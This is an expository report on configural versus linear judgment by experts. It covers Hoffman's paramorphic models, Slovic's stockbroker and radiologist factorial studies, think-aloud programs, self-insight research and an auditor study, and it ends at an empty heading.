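# Configural judgment by experts and the limits of linear models of judges

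## Linear models of a judge and what configural judgment would be

In configural judgment, the effect of one piece of information depends on the values of others. A physician judges configurally if she interprets a fever differently depending on whether the patient has a rash, but not if she adds a fixed amount of concern for each symptom. Psychologists have studied the difference since the 1950s, mostly by asking experts to judge many cases, each described by the same short list of facts, and then fitting equations to their answers. A related problem comes up in artificial intelligence, where developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then train an AI system to produce outputs that the model scores highly.

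In this report, the judge is the person whose judgments a researcher studies. A cue is one item of information the judge receives about a case, such as a test score or a sign on an X-ray. The criterion is the true state or later outcome the judge tries to predict, such as whether a patient is psychotic.

### The experts' claim and Meehl's prediction

Slovic (1968) observed in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* that experts generally claim to use information configurally. Many financial analysts, for example, hold that nobody can interpret a recent change in a stock's price without knowing the accompanying sales volume. Faust (1989) reports the same claim from clinicians in *Data integration in legal evaluations*. According to *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, by Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, the idea that this ability might give a person an advantage over a mechanical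 formula goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954.

Meehl also made a testable prediction from this idea. The task was to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) quotes the talk in which Meehl ranked three ways of making this judgment. He expected student clinicians to do worst because they combine the scores in a nearly linear way, weight them poorly, and give different answers to identical profiles. A discriminant function, a weighted sum fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses, would do better because it has the best weights and applies them consistently. Skilled clinicians would do best. They also weight the scores imperfectly and are sometimes inconsistent, but Meehl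 expected that these errors would "not wash out the configural gain".

The prediction requires that the clinician read the scores configurally and that the link between the scores and the diagnosis also be configural. If the link is not configural, the clinician gains nothing by reading the scores that way. Goldberg (1969), in *The Search for Configural Relationships in Personality Assessment*, dates Meehl's prediction about this link to 1956 and reports that no configural method improved on a simple linear function when tested on new cases. How Meehl's clinicians performed is a separate question, because a person can judge configurally even when doing so does not improve accuracy.

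### A weighted sum and its alternatives

The linear model of a judge is a weighted sum of the cues:

J = a + Σ bᵢXᵢ

J is the predicted judgment, each Xᵢ is the value of one cue, each bᵢ is that cue's weight, and a is a constant. The researcher chooses the weights that make the sum match the judge's own judgments as closely as possible. Because the model is fitted to the judgments and not to the criterion, it reproduces the judge's weights, including any mistaken ones. Meehl's discriminant function, by contrast, was a formula for the diagnosis itself. The linear fit (R_s), which is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments, measures how closely the model reproduces the judgments.

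To allow for configural judgment, a researcher can add products of cues:

J = a + Σ bᵢXᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼXᵢXⱼ

With two cues, raising X₁ by one unit now changes the judgment by b₁ + c₁₂X₂, so the effect of the first cue depends on the second. Statisticians call this an interaction, and call the effect of a single cue, averaged over the others, a main effect. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out both kinds of model, with a product version that consisted only of pairwise products. Nine cues make 36 pairs, and an equation with 36 extra weights will fit some of the noise in a hundred judgments, which is why testing on fresh cases matters so much in this literature.

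A weighted sum can also fail when a judge uses a single cue in a curvilinear way. For example, a judge may treat a rise in one score as trivial near the average and alarming near the top. The relation between cue and judgment is then a curve, but its shape doesn't depend on the other cues, so this use of the cue is not configural. The table gives invented judgments for two cues, X and Y, under one rule of each kind.

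| Rule | Value of Y | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvilinear: J = X² + Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Curvilinear: J = X² + Y | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Configural: J = X + Y + XY | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Configural: J = X + Y + XY | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Under the curvilinear rule, moving X from 1 to 2 adds three points whether Y is 0 or 2. Under the configural rule, the same move adds one point when Y is 0 and three when Y is 2. A plain weighted sum fits neither rule exactly, so a researcher cannot tell from an imperfect linear fit alone which kind of rule the judge followed. Hoffman used the word "configurational" for both kinds.

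Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt (1981), in *The Role of Integral Displays in Decision Making*, measured configurality as the share of variance due to interactions. They built three criteria from two cues, X and Y, each ranging from −9 to 9 with a mean of zero. The additive criterion, (X + Y + 18)/2, had a configurality of 0. A mixed criterion, (2XY + 9X + 9Y + 162)/27, had a configurality of .46, and the third, (XY + 81)/9, had a configurality of 1.00. In the third, a high X raises the criterion when Y is positive and lowers it by as much when Y is negative, so X has no effect on average, and a weighted sum of X and Y cannot predict the criterion.

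### Forms that configural judgment can take

One cue can strengthen, weaken, cancel or reverse the effect of another. Edgell and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a physician who must decide between two equally common strains of flu from two symptoms, each with two values. When the second symptom takes its first value, the first symptom is highly informative, and the probability of flu 1 is .9 for one of its values and .1 for the other. When the second symptom takes its other value, the probability of flu 1 is .5 regardless of the first symptom. Used alone, the first symptom is moderately useful, with probabilities of .7 and .3, while the second is useless, even though it determines how informative the first one is.

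A crossover interaction occurs when the level of one cue reverses the effect of another. A stockbroker in Slovic's study treated a high dividend yield as a good sign in a company whose profit margins were falling and as a bad sign in one whose margins were rising. The broker reasoned that a large dividend partly compensates for earnings that look poor, but that a company with good growth ahead does not usually pay one, so a high yield there suggests that too little money is going into growth.

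Conjunctive and disjunctive rules are configural in another way, because the weight of a cue depends on whether it is high or low relative to the rest of the profile. In Ganzach's example, two patients have the same average on two equally important tests, where higher scores mean sicker. Say one patient scores 60 and 60 and the other 80 and 40. A judge who averages the scores rates the patients alike. A disjunctive judge gives most weight to the highest score and rates the second patient as more disturbed than the first, while a conjunctive judge gives most weight to the lowest score and rates the second patient as less disturbed. Ganzach detects such rules by adding one term to the linear model, the spread of a patient's standardised scores around that patient's mean. A positive weight on this term suggests a disjunctive rule, and a negative weight suggests a conjunctive one.

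A nonlinear scale can also produce this ordering. A judge who squared each score and added the squares would get 7,200 for the first patient and 8,000 for the second, with no interaction between the tests. Ganzach acknowledges this rival explanation but prefers the configural one as more parsimonious, since it does not require a new subjective scale for each situation. Parsimony does not rule out that some of what the spread term picks up is curvilinear.

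### Fit and reliability

A judge who sees the same case twice may give two different answers. No equation in the cues can predict the difference, because the cues are the same both times. Anyone assessing what a linear model fails to predict therefore needs to know how much of the variation in the judge's answers is predictable from the cues.

Suppose that each judgment is the sum of a stable response to the cues and a random slip. The judge's reliability, which is the correlation between two sets of judgments on the same cases, then equals the share of variance that belongs to the stable part. An equation that reproduced the stable part perfectly would still correlate with either set of judgments at only the square root of the reliability. Hoffman therefore divided the observed fit by that ceiling:

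corrected R = R_s / √reliability

Hoffman applied the correction to two people who rated the intelligence of 100 persons from nine cues and rated the same profiles again several days later. Judge 15 had a linear fit of .948 and a reliability of .876, which sets the ceiling at .936, so the corrected value is slightly above 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but dividing one estimate by another can be expected to give such a value occasionally. For practical purposes, a weighted sum of the cues accounted for everything repeatable in this judge's ratings.

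Judge 18 had a linear fit of .829 and a reliability of .836, which gives a fit of .907 when corrected for unreliability. The uncorrected fit leaves about 31% of all the variance in the ratings unexplained, but roughly half of that is the judge's own inconsistency. The corrected fit leaves 17.7% of the reliable variance unexplained (1 − .907²). When Hoffman tried the equations on fresh profiles, the fits were .937 and .837, so overfitting explains little of the result.

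The 17.7% could come from interactions between cues, from nonlinear relationships between single cues and the judgment, or from anything else that Judge 18 did consistently and that a weighted sum cannot express. Hoffman chose these two judges to illustrate a method, and two are too few to show much about how common either sort of judge is.

### Paramorphic representation

A linear model of Judge 15's ratings does not show that the judge multiplied nine numbers by nine weights and added them up. Hoffman used a simple algebraic example to warn against this inference. Suppose that the formula J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts a judge's ratings from two cues. The simpler formula J = X + Y predicts exactly the same ratings for positive scores, because X² + Y² + 2XY is the square of X + Y. No set of judgments could favour one formula over the other, so there is no more reason to say that the judge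 was "using" one than the other.

Hoffman called a model of a judge a paramorphic representation because it can predict what the judge will do without describing the underlying process. The term comes from mineralogy. Aragonite and calcite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph.

The definition of configural judgment still holds despite this, because it concerns how judgments respond to cues. In both of Hoffman's formulas, one more point of X adds one point to the judgment whatever Y is, so neither is configural, even with a product term. But a high linear fit does not establish that the rule is additive. A judge who multiplies Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt's two cues on their original scale, from 1 to 19, is configural in every case, since each point of X adds nineteen times as much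 when Y is 19 as when Y is 1. Yet both cues always raise the judgment, and a weighted sum captures about 86% of the variance, for a linear fit of .93. If the same cues are centred on zero before the judge multiplies them, a weighted sum captures none of the variance, so the linear fit depends on the range of cases as well as on the rule.

Faust notes that simple linear models can usually duplicate clinical judgments that supposedly rest on configural analysis, and treats clinicians' belief in their complex strategies as largely illusory. Duplication alone would not establish that the belief is illusory. It does show that any complex strategy the clinicians used led to nearly the same answers as a linear model in the cases studied, which matters in practice.

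### Three questions for each case

People arguing about configural judgment tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the judge uses configural rules, how much of the judgment depends on them, and whether they make the judgment more accurate.

To show that a judge lets one cue change the meaning of another, a researcher looks for interactions too large or too regular to be chance, and tries to rule out nonlinear scales as their source. People can learn to use cues in this way. Edgell and colleagues had 181 students diagnose simulated flu patients over 400 trials, with the right answer shown after each. In the two conditions where one cue altered the meaning of just one other, the students learned the interaction but relied on it less than on a single cue of equal validity. On a scale that runs to .5, the average weight was .04 for the interaction and .21 for the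 single cue in one condition, and .07 and .11 in the other. Goldsmith and Schvaneveldt's students made little progress with the purely configural criterion in their first hundred trials, though a group that went on for 600 trials learned it well. The students in both studies were novices who received immediate feedback, which is much less available in a clinic.

Answering the second question requires measuring the share of reliable variance in the judgments that interactions explain beyond a weighted sum, though the sum may already have absorbed part of a configural rule. Only the third question requires data on the outcome, because the part of the judgment that a weighted sum misses must correlate with the part of the outcome that a weighted sum misses.

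Meehl's prediction holds only if the answers to the first and third questions are yes and the gain is large enough to outweigh the clinician's inconsistency and poor weights. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to another. Ganzach reanalysed the ratings of Meehl's 29 clinicians and found a statistically clear disjunctive pattern in 25 of them. The pattern was stronger among the experts than among the trainees, but it added only about one percentage point to the variance explained, and the experts were no more accurate.

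## Psychologists' stated rules compared with a weighted sum

Experts who say they judge configurally can often describe the rules they follow. A researcher can turn such a description into an equation and check how well it predicts the expert's judgments. Hoffman reported an early attempt at this, using a 1957 dissertation by H. T. Martin. Martin had interviewed five counselling psychologists at length about how they judged a person's sociability from eight scales of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a personality questionnaire. Hoffman used one of them, Psychologist D, as an illustration.

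### Psychologist D

D rated sociability on a scale that ran up to 9. For a rating of 7 or more, D generally wanted high scores on at least two of three scales (Exhibition, Dominance and Heterosexuality) and an average or low score on Abasement, which measures self-blame and submissiveness. For a low rating, D wanted roughly the opposite pattern. D counted a score as high if it was at least one standard deviation above the mean.

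The other four scales worked in pairs. Deference and Succorance (the wish for help and sympathy) raised the rating if both were extremely low, lowered it if both were extremely high, and otherwise left it unchanged. Change and Affiliation had no effect unless both were quite high or both quite low. If both were extremely low in a profile that otherwise deserved a high rating, D suspected the test was unreliable.

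Much of this describes a weighted sum. D gave higher ratings as the first three scales rose and Abasement fell, and said that a high Exhibition score offsets a high Abasement score. The rules are configural mainly in the pairs, where one scale matters only if the other is also extreme.

Hoffman translated D's description into six predictors, four of them single scales and two of them products (Change × Affiliation and Succorance × Deference). Because D claimed to ignore most scores near the mean, Hoffman also transformed the predictors so that extreme values counted for more, up to a limit. He then fitted weights to D's ratings and compared this configural model with a plain weighted sum of the scales. After correction for overfitting, the configural model had a multiple correlation of .88 with D's ratings (about 77% of the variance), and the linear model had one of .91 (about 83%).

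This result counts against Hoffman's translation more clearly than it counts against D. The configural model replaced the four paired scales with their products, so it lacked information that the linear model had. Testing whether D used interactions at all would have meant keeping all eight scales and adding the products. Multiplication also represents what D said poorly. On scales with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, scores of 80 and 50 have a product of 4,000, and scores of 63 and 63 have a product of 3,969. D would ignore the first pair because only one score is high, but might count the second, and no transformation of the product can separate them.

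Even a perfect translation might have improved the prediction very little. If two scales are independent and normally distributed, both will be at least one standard deviation from the mean in the same direction in only about 5% of profiles. Even if D followed the pair rules exactly as described, they would have affected few ratings.

Hoffman also compared how important D thought each predictor was with how important it was in the fitted model. In these studies, judges divided 100 points among the predictors. Hoffman set the points beside each predictor's relative weight:

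wᵢ = βᵢrᵢ / R²

Here βᵢ is the predictor's standardised regression weight, rᵢ is its correlation with the judgments, and R is the multiple correlation. The relative weights add up to 1, so they divide the predicted variance among the predictors. D had overrated both interaction terms, and Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

Relative weight can understate how much a judge uses a cue, which matters for this conclusion. Suppose two standardised cues correlate at .707, and a judge computes .8 times the first minus .566 times the second. The second cue then has no correlation with the judgments, so its relative weight is zero, even though the judge uses it in every case. A rule that seldom applies also tends to get a low relative weight, though the judge may consider it important because it matters a great deal when it does apply. Hoffman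 gave no margin of error for the weights and called his generalisations perhaps reckless, since they came from a single judge.

### Programs built from thinking aloud

The psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz collected verbal evidence closer to the act of judging by having clinical psychologists and neurologists think aloud into a tape recorder while they made diagnoses. One task was to interpret MMPI profiles. He used the recordings to write computer programs that simulated their reasoning. The programs were sequences of branching rules, in which the answer to one question about a case determined the next question.

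A much smaller tree shows how such rules work. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, describe one that a team of paediatricians designed to decide whether to give a young child with pneumonia a macrolide antibiotic. The doctor first asks whether the child has had a fever for more than two days. If not, the doctor doesn't prescribe it. If so, the doctor asks whether the child is older than three, and prescribes it only if the answer is yes. The child's age affects the decision only when the fever has lasted more than two days, so the rule is configural. Kleinmuntz's rules were more complicated, and applying one did not always settle the case.

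A branching program can express rules that Hoffman's equation could not. D's rule for Deference and Succorance becomes an instruction to leave the rating unchanged unless both scores are extreme in the same direction. D's suspicion of certain profiles can become a branch that marks the test as questionable instead of changing the rating. A program can also reproduce more of an expert's work than a numerical rating. *Simulation of a Psychological Decision Process in Personnel Selection* describes a program that modelled a psychologist who assessed applicants for clerical jobs. Like the psychologist, it produced interpretive comments on each applicant as well as a recommendation on whether to hire.

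The best argument for listening to experts is that a regression may miss a rule that doesn't fit the form of equation the researcher has chosen. In the late 1960s Kleinmuntz was unusual in finding evidence of configural judgment, and it was unclear whether other researchers had failed to find it because their judges did not use configural rules or because their models were inadequate.

According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, Kleinmuntz showed in 1963 that configural rules modelled on experts' reading of the MMPI could also improve judgment when applied mechanically. Such an improvement could come from the rules' consistency rather than their configural content, and a linear model of the expert is equally consistent. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to compare the rules with a linear model of the same expert on new cases.

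The pneumonia tree correctly classified 72% of the children who were at high risk of the relevant infection, while a scoring system based on logistic regression, which weighted the same two cues, identified 75%. This comparison measured accuracy, not how well the tree reproduced a doctor's judgments. The tree detected slightly fewer high-risk children but saved effort, because it needed only its first question for almost 40% of the children.

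### One judgment at two levels

In 1979, Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz compared regression with process tracing, which follows the steps of a judgment through think-aloud records and similar evidence. They argued that the two methods describe the same judgment at different levels. On this view, a linear model can fit a psychologist's judgments well even when the psychologist truthfully reports using branching rules.

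A shortcut called Take The Best, which Katsikopoulos and colleagues discuss, shows how this is possible. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person first checks the most informative cue, perhaps whether each city has a university. If only one does, the person picks that city and ignores the other cues. If the cities are tied, the person checks the next cue, such as whether each has a football team. Nuremberg and Leipzig both have universities, so the person chooses between them using the football cue.

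If three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the city with the larger total is chosen, a difference on the first cue outweighs the other two cues together, and a difference on the second outweighs the third. The weighted sum therefore always produces the same choices as the shortcut. Someone using the shortcut never adds anything up, but nobody could tell that from the choices alone.

How well a weighted sum matches the pneumonia tree depends on what the researcher uses the sum to predict. Suppose each answer is yes for half of the children and the two answers are independent. If the researcher scores a prescription as 1 and a refusal as 0, the best weighted sum explains two-thirds of the variance, a linear fit of .82. But if the researcher counts the yes answers and predicts a prescription whenever there are two, the sum reproduces every decision.

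The tree may not match the doctor's thinking either. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that asking about age first and fever second would produce the same prescriptions. A branching program can therefore be as paramorphic as a regression. To learn the order of the steps, a researcher needs evidence from the process, such as what the judge says while working or which information the judge looks up. Researchers have recorded eye movements alongside think-aloud reports, and have put information in envelopes that people had to open to read.

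### Meehl's view of the clinician

Meehl is best known for finding that statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that he would have favoured nonlinear models of how clinicians think. They concede that this is partly speculation, because he never built such models. As evidence, they cite his 1954 book, in which he questioned whether linear models capture the essence of human judgment and likened diagnosis to creating a scientific theory by proposing, testing and refining hypotheses. In 1959 he wrote that an experienced clinician might be able to "discriminate quite complex and subtle higher-order patterns" in a test profile.

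These passages fit Meehl's prediction of a configural gain for skilled clinicians, but they give weaker support to the kind of nonlinear model that Katsikopoulos and colleagues prefer. Take The Best is nonlinear because it ignores information, which suits a person with little time, whereas Meehl's clinician picks up patterns that a simpler reading would miss. Katsikopoulos and colleagues consider configural models with many interactions too complex to plausibly describe a mind with limited resources, and that objection also applies to Meehl's clinician.

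They also suggest why clinicians might not use such shortcuts. Clinicians seldom get the feedback needed to learn which cues are best, and people who must justify their decisions process information more thoroughly and let advantages and disadvantages offset each other. If clinicians work that way, a weighted sum may be a fairly good description of their thinking as well as their answers.

Meehl's distinction between diagnosis and prognosis matters more for the linear-model studies. In prognosis, the clinician predicts from the information available at one point, and a bad idea makes the prediction worse. In diagnosis, the clinician can ask further questions, drop a wrong guess and use it to find a better one. Meehl thought that a therapist's guesses might be wrong more than half the time and still be worth making. D received all eight scores at once, as judges in this literature usually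 do. A linear model fitted to such ratings can't show how well a clinician chooses the next question, though a think-aloud record might.

### What self-report can show

In 1976 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from six experiments that people are unaware of the factors that affect their judgments. If that is right in general, D's account is weak evidence of how D made the judgments. Studies that compare people's stated weights with their fitted weights have had more mixed results.

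Hoffman compared the points that two judges of intelligence assigned to the cues with the relative weights fitted to their judgments. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the weights, while Judge 15's were further off, especially for three of the cues. Yet a weighted sum completely explained Judge 15's repeatable judgments, but not Judge 18's. A judge can follow a linear rule and still describe it badly, so a mismatch between stated and fitted weights is not a sign of configural judgment.

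In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British GPs tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that also contained other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their decisions. This comparison alone doesn't show whether they recognised either policy well.

Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection, at least about weights. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had laypeople choose between homes to rent or between films, then report how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used. For homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was .80 in one sample and .86 in another. For films it was .57. When 147 decision scientists predicted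 the correlation for homes, their average guess was .44.

Participants reported their method less accurately. The researchers considered six methods, which were full weighing and combinations of common shortcuts. The proportion of people who correctly identified their own was 35% and 36% for homes and 47% for films, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Other people who saw the same choices, and were paid to be accurate, were worse at reporting both the weights and the method. Participants' reports therefore contained information that an outsider could not infer from the choices.

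An expert who claims to judge configurally is describing a method, and method is what these participants reported less accurately. But the comparison with D is loose. The participants were expressing their own tastes, the researchers had told them in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and the available methods were simplifications rather than rules by which one cue changes the meaning of another.

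A mismatch can also be the researcher's fault. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of self-insight try to recover a judge's policy twice, once by statistics and once by asking the judge, and that either attempt can fail. When people who had made triage decisions were offered descriptions of how they might have decided, many chose ones in which the information they looked for depended on what they had already found, or in which a good value on one cue could not make up for a bad value on another. A judge who decides in these ways has to give a misleading answer when asked to divide 100 points among the cues, however good the judge's insight.

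Researchers can also use experts' stated principles to find real configural patterns. When deciding how far to intervene in child abuse cases, expert social workers judge more configurally than nonexperts because they give extra weight to the more favourable cues. This fits the theories social workers learn, which emphasise a family's strengths.

D's description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about particular combinations of scores. Those combinations are rare in ordinary profiles, so ordinary profiles are a poor test of it. A researcher can construct cases where the combinations are common, as Slovic did with the stockbroker whose explanation of dividend yields matched an interaction in the ratings.

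## Radiologists and stockbrokers judging designed cases

In ordinary cases, cues tend to go together. A company with good prospects usually has rising earnings too, so when a broker likes such companies, a researcher cannot easily tell which fact mattered, or whether one changed the meaning of the other. A factorial design avoids this problem by asking the judge about every possible combination of cue values.

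### How the design separates the effects

Two cues with two values each make four cases, three cues make eight, and so on. Each value of a cue appears equally often with each value of every other cue, so the cues are uncorrelated and the researcher can calculate their effects from simple averages:

main effect of X = average judgment when X is high − average judgment when X is low

interaction of X and Y = ½ × (effect of X when Y is high − effect of X when Y is low)

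If raising X adds three points to the judgment when Y is high and one point when Y is low, the main effect of X is 2 and the interaction is 1. If raising X instead added one point when Y is high and subtracted one when Y is low, the interaction would still be 1 but the main effect would be 0.

Analysis of variance, the standard technique for such data, turns these numbers into shares of the variance in the judgments. When every cue has two values, an effect of size d contributes d²/4 to the variance, whether it is a main effect or an interaction. The contributions don't overlap, so the researcher doesn't have to divide credit between correlated cues, which was a problem with Hoffman's relative weights.

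When each cue has only two values, a straight line fits the effect of any single cue. The rating scale can still produce what looks like an interaction, because a judge who is reluctant to go above 8 will raise the rating less for a second good sign than for the first. But this reluctance cannot make a good sign lower the rating. A crossover interaction, in which a cue raises the rating in some cases and lowers it in others, is therefore better evidence of configural judgment than an interaction in which a cue only matters more in some cases than in others.

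The design makes unusual combinations of cues as common as typical ones. The shares of variance therefore describe judgments of the designed cases, and the variance in an expert's everyday judgments might divide quite differently.

### Nine radiologists and seven signs

Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer applied the method to medicine in *An Analysis of Variance Model for the Assessment of Configural Cue Utilization in Clinical Judgment* (1968). Nine radiologists judged how likely 96 invented stomach ulcers were to be malignant. They judged each ulcer from a description of seven signs that a radiologist might see on an X-ray, not from an X-ray itself.

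The radiologists used the signs configurally in many instances, but Slovic reports that this had only a slight influence overall and that a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variability in their diagnoses. In *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, Brown and Solomon (1989) report that all the interactions together accounted for about 10% of the variance, which they describe as one of the highest figures in the psychological literature.

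The radiologists also disagreed widely, with a median correlation of only .38 between two radiologists' ratings. Interactions of this size could not account for that disagreement. If two radiologists had weighted the signs identically and differed only in interactions that made up 10% of the variance, their ratings would have correlated at about .9, before allowing for any inconsistency in their judgments. The researchers could trace disagreements to differences in how individual radiologists used the signs. Linear models can therefore describe individual experts fairly well and still show that they follow different policies.

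### Two stockbrokers and 128 companies

Slovic then tried the method on two young stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience. Broker A helped design the task. Asked for the smallest set of facts on which he could comfortably base a recommendation, he chose 11 from Standard & Poor's company reports. They included dividend yield, near-term prospects, the price-to-earnings ratio, several trends in earnings and profits, and three trends from charts of price and trading volume. He agreed that he could still judge a company if each fact had only two values, such as high or low, or up or down.

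Eleven two-valued cues make 2,048 combinations, too many to rate. Slovic used 128 of them, chosen so that he could estimate all the main effects and the interactions between pairs of cues. This required him to assume that interactions among three or more cues were negligible. The brokers took home a notebook describing the companies, and each spent about ten hours over three weeks rating them. The scale ran from 1, a strong recommendation not to buy, to 9, a strong recommendation to buy.

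Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only .32. Near-term prospects had the largest effect on A's ratings, which averaged 2.17 points higher when prospects were good. The yearly trend in earnings had the largest effect on B's ratings but hardly moved A's average rating. A regarded himself as a technical analyst, who relies on price and volume charts, and he did use the three chart trends more than B did.

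Five of the 11 cues that Broker A had picked had no significant main effect on his ratings. Slovic found this noteworthy because A had given an elaborate reason for including each one. He suggested that 11 cues might have been too many to use at once. But four of the five (yield, yearly earnings, volume, and the trend in the stock's recent high points) took part in significant interactions, which a linear model of A's ratings would have missed. The fifth, the number of shares outstanding, had no detectable effect.

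### Three ways to count the same interactions

How much of the brokers' judgment was configural depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects, share of variance | 72% | 80% |
| Interactions, share of variance | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions, share of summed effect sizes | 27% | 19% |
| Interactions plus the main effects of the cues in them, share of summed effect sizes | 36% | 85% |

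The first two rows use squared effects and the third does not. Broker A's effect for near-term prospects (2.17) was five to six times as large as his interaction between yield and profit margins (.39). Squaring raises the ratio to about 31, so near-term prospects explained 33% of the variance and the interaction about 1%. A broker with a few large main effects and several small interactions will always look more linear by variance than by effect size.

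Slovic thought that an index based on effect size might be a better guide to the psychology of judgment than one based on variance. He asked each broker to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. Broker A's points came very close to the effect-size index, and Broker B's matched it less well. The variance index was far from both brokers' points because it exaggerated the gap between strong and weak cues. These results support effect size only if experts know their own weights. They also concern the importance of whole cues, so they are little help in determining how much of that importance is configural.

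Adding up effect sizes has its own bias. An effect in Broker A's ratings had to reach about .35 to be statistically significant, so any chance effect included in the total added at least that much. Eleven cues form 55 pairs, so at a 5% threshold, two or three pairwise interactions would be expected to be significant even if the broker never used cues configurally. Each broker had five significant pairwise interactions, and Broker A also had a significant interaction among three cues.

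The last row follows a suggestion that Slovic drew from other researchers' discussions of linear and configural models. If two cues interact, their main effects may be part of the same configural rule, so they should count as configural too. This gives 36% for Broker A and 85% for Broker B. Slovic calls these figures configural variance, but they come from summed effect sizes. Using variance instead gives about 9% for Broker A and 75% for Broker B.

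Broker B's figure is so high because his small interactions happened to involve his strongest cues. The yearly trend in earnings raised his ratings by 2.11 points on average. Its interaction with the price-to-earnings ratio was .55, so rising earnings added about 2.7 points at one value of the ratio and 1.6 at the other. Counting the entire effect as configural ignores the fact that rising earnings raised his ratings substantially at both values. The 85% is best read as an upper limit, which assumes that every cue in a significant interaction works only through configural rules.

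The 7% and 5% matter most for predicting the brokers' ratings because they measure what a weighted sum would lose in cases like these. The sum also missed the 21% of the variance in A's ratings and 15% in B's that belonged to none of the significant effects. Each broker apparently rated each company only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of this remainder was inconsistency and how much came from rules too complex for the design to detect.

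### Volume and price

Two interactions appeared in both brokers' ratings, and each combined trading volume with a trend in price. Two random sets of five pairs, drawn from the 55 possible, would share two or more pairs only about 6% of the time. Slovic found that the shared interactions had almost the same form for both brokers.

One of them involved the support trend, the direction of a line drawn through a stock's recent low points. Slovic's averages and effect sizes imply the following mean ratings.

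| Broker | Support trend | Volume falling | Volume rising | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rising | 5.72 | 5.97 | +.25 |
| A | Falling | 5.66 | 5.13 | −.53 |
| B | Rising | 3.97 | 4.65 | +.68 |
| B | Falling | 3.69 | 3.53 | −.16 |

Broker A explained that a stock whose price falls on low volume is strong, because its owners are confident enough to keep it. If the price falls on high volume, everyone is selling. When the price is rising, high volume means many people want to buy, while low volume suggests little confidence in the stock's future.

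Broker A gave this explanation after Slovic showed him a graph of the interaction and asked him to explain it, so the match between his reason and his ratings is not an independent test. He also explained why rising earnings were a worse sign than falling earnings when the support trend was up. He said the stock might already have made its move, while a rising price despite poor earnings might mean that "the smart money knows" better earnings are coming. He could probably have explained the opposite pattern too. The volume rule deserves more confidence because a second broker, B, also showed it, although B's drop of .16 is small enough to be chance.

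Reversals like this seem to be rare. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, reports that researchers at the Oregon Research Institute, where Slovic worked, spent more than ten years looking for cases in which one cue reverses the effect of another. The only good examples they found involved stock-market indicators. Rorer compares these with student admissions, where a committee may tolerate lower grades from an applicant who is poor but is unlikely to prefer lower grades.

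The companies were invented and had no later share prices, so Slovic could show that the brokers interpreted volume differently in different cases, but not that doing so would have been profitable.

### Auditors and a predicted interaction

Slovic found the brokers' interactions by testing every pair. Brown and Solomon argued that such undirected searches are likely to miss configural judgment, and that a researcher should first find a task whose logic requires it. Earlier studies had mostly asked auditors to evaluate a company's internal controls, the checks it uses to prevent errors in its accounts. In a typical study from 1974, all the interactions together explained 6.4% of the variance on average. Brown and Solomon saw no reason why an expert would need to combine the cues configurally in those tasks.

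They chose a different task, in which an auditor judges the risk that a company's books list customer debts that don't exist. The auditor can write to the customers to confirm what they owe, or can verify the original sales and see whether the customers later pay. The two checks provide much of the same evidence, so the second should reduce the risk much less when the auditor has already done the first.

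The participants were 95 auditors at one national firm, with three to four years' experience. Each rated the risk on a 100-point scale for 16 checklists, which varied whether staff had completed each of five procedures. The average ratings for the 45 auditors who clearly showed the predicted pattern were:

| | Sales and payments not checked | Sales and payments checked |
|---|---|---|
| Customers not asked to confirm | 74.5 | 33.9 |
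| Customers asked to confirm | 28.5 | 23.2 |

Asking customers to confirm their debts lowered the perceived risk by 46 points if the auditor had not done the other check, and by 11 points if the auditor had. This difference is larger than it would be if each check cut the risk by the same proportion regardless of the other. In that case, doing both would have left a risk of about 13.

Brown and Solomon counted an interaction as present if it explained more than 4% of the variance in an auditor's ratings. By this standard, 79 of the 95 auditors had at least one. That count is weak evidence of configural judgment, because 16 ratings are just enough to estimate an average, five main effects and ten interactions, with none left over to measure inconsistency. Random slips could easily push one of the ten interactions past 4%.

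The prediction about a particular pair had much stronger support. The expected interaction passed the threshold in 46 auditors and had the expected form in 45 of them. The other nine interactions passed it in an average of about ten auditors each. Nearly half of the participants had just completed an internal-control task in which they showed no configural judgment, so the result supports the view that configural judgment depends on the task as well as the person.

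In the 46 auditors who met the threshold, the interaction explained an average of 12.7% of the variance. Brown and Solomon compare this with the 6.4% for all interactions in the 1974 study, but their average leaves out the auditors below the threshold, so it overstates the size of the interaction in the whole group. Across all 95 auditors, the interaction must have explained between about 6% and 8% of the variance. That is still more than the largest single interaction in the 1974 study, which averaged under 4%.

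### Whether explained variance is the right test

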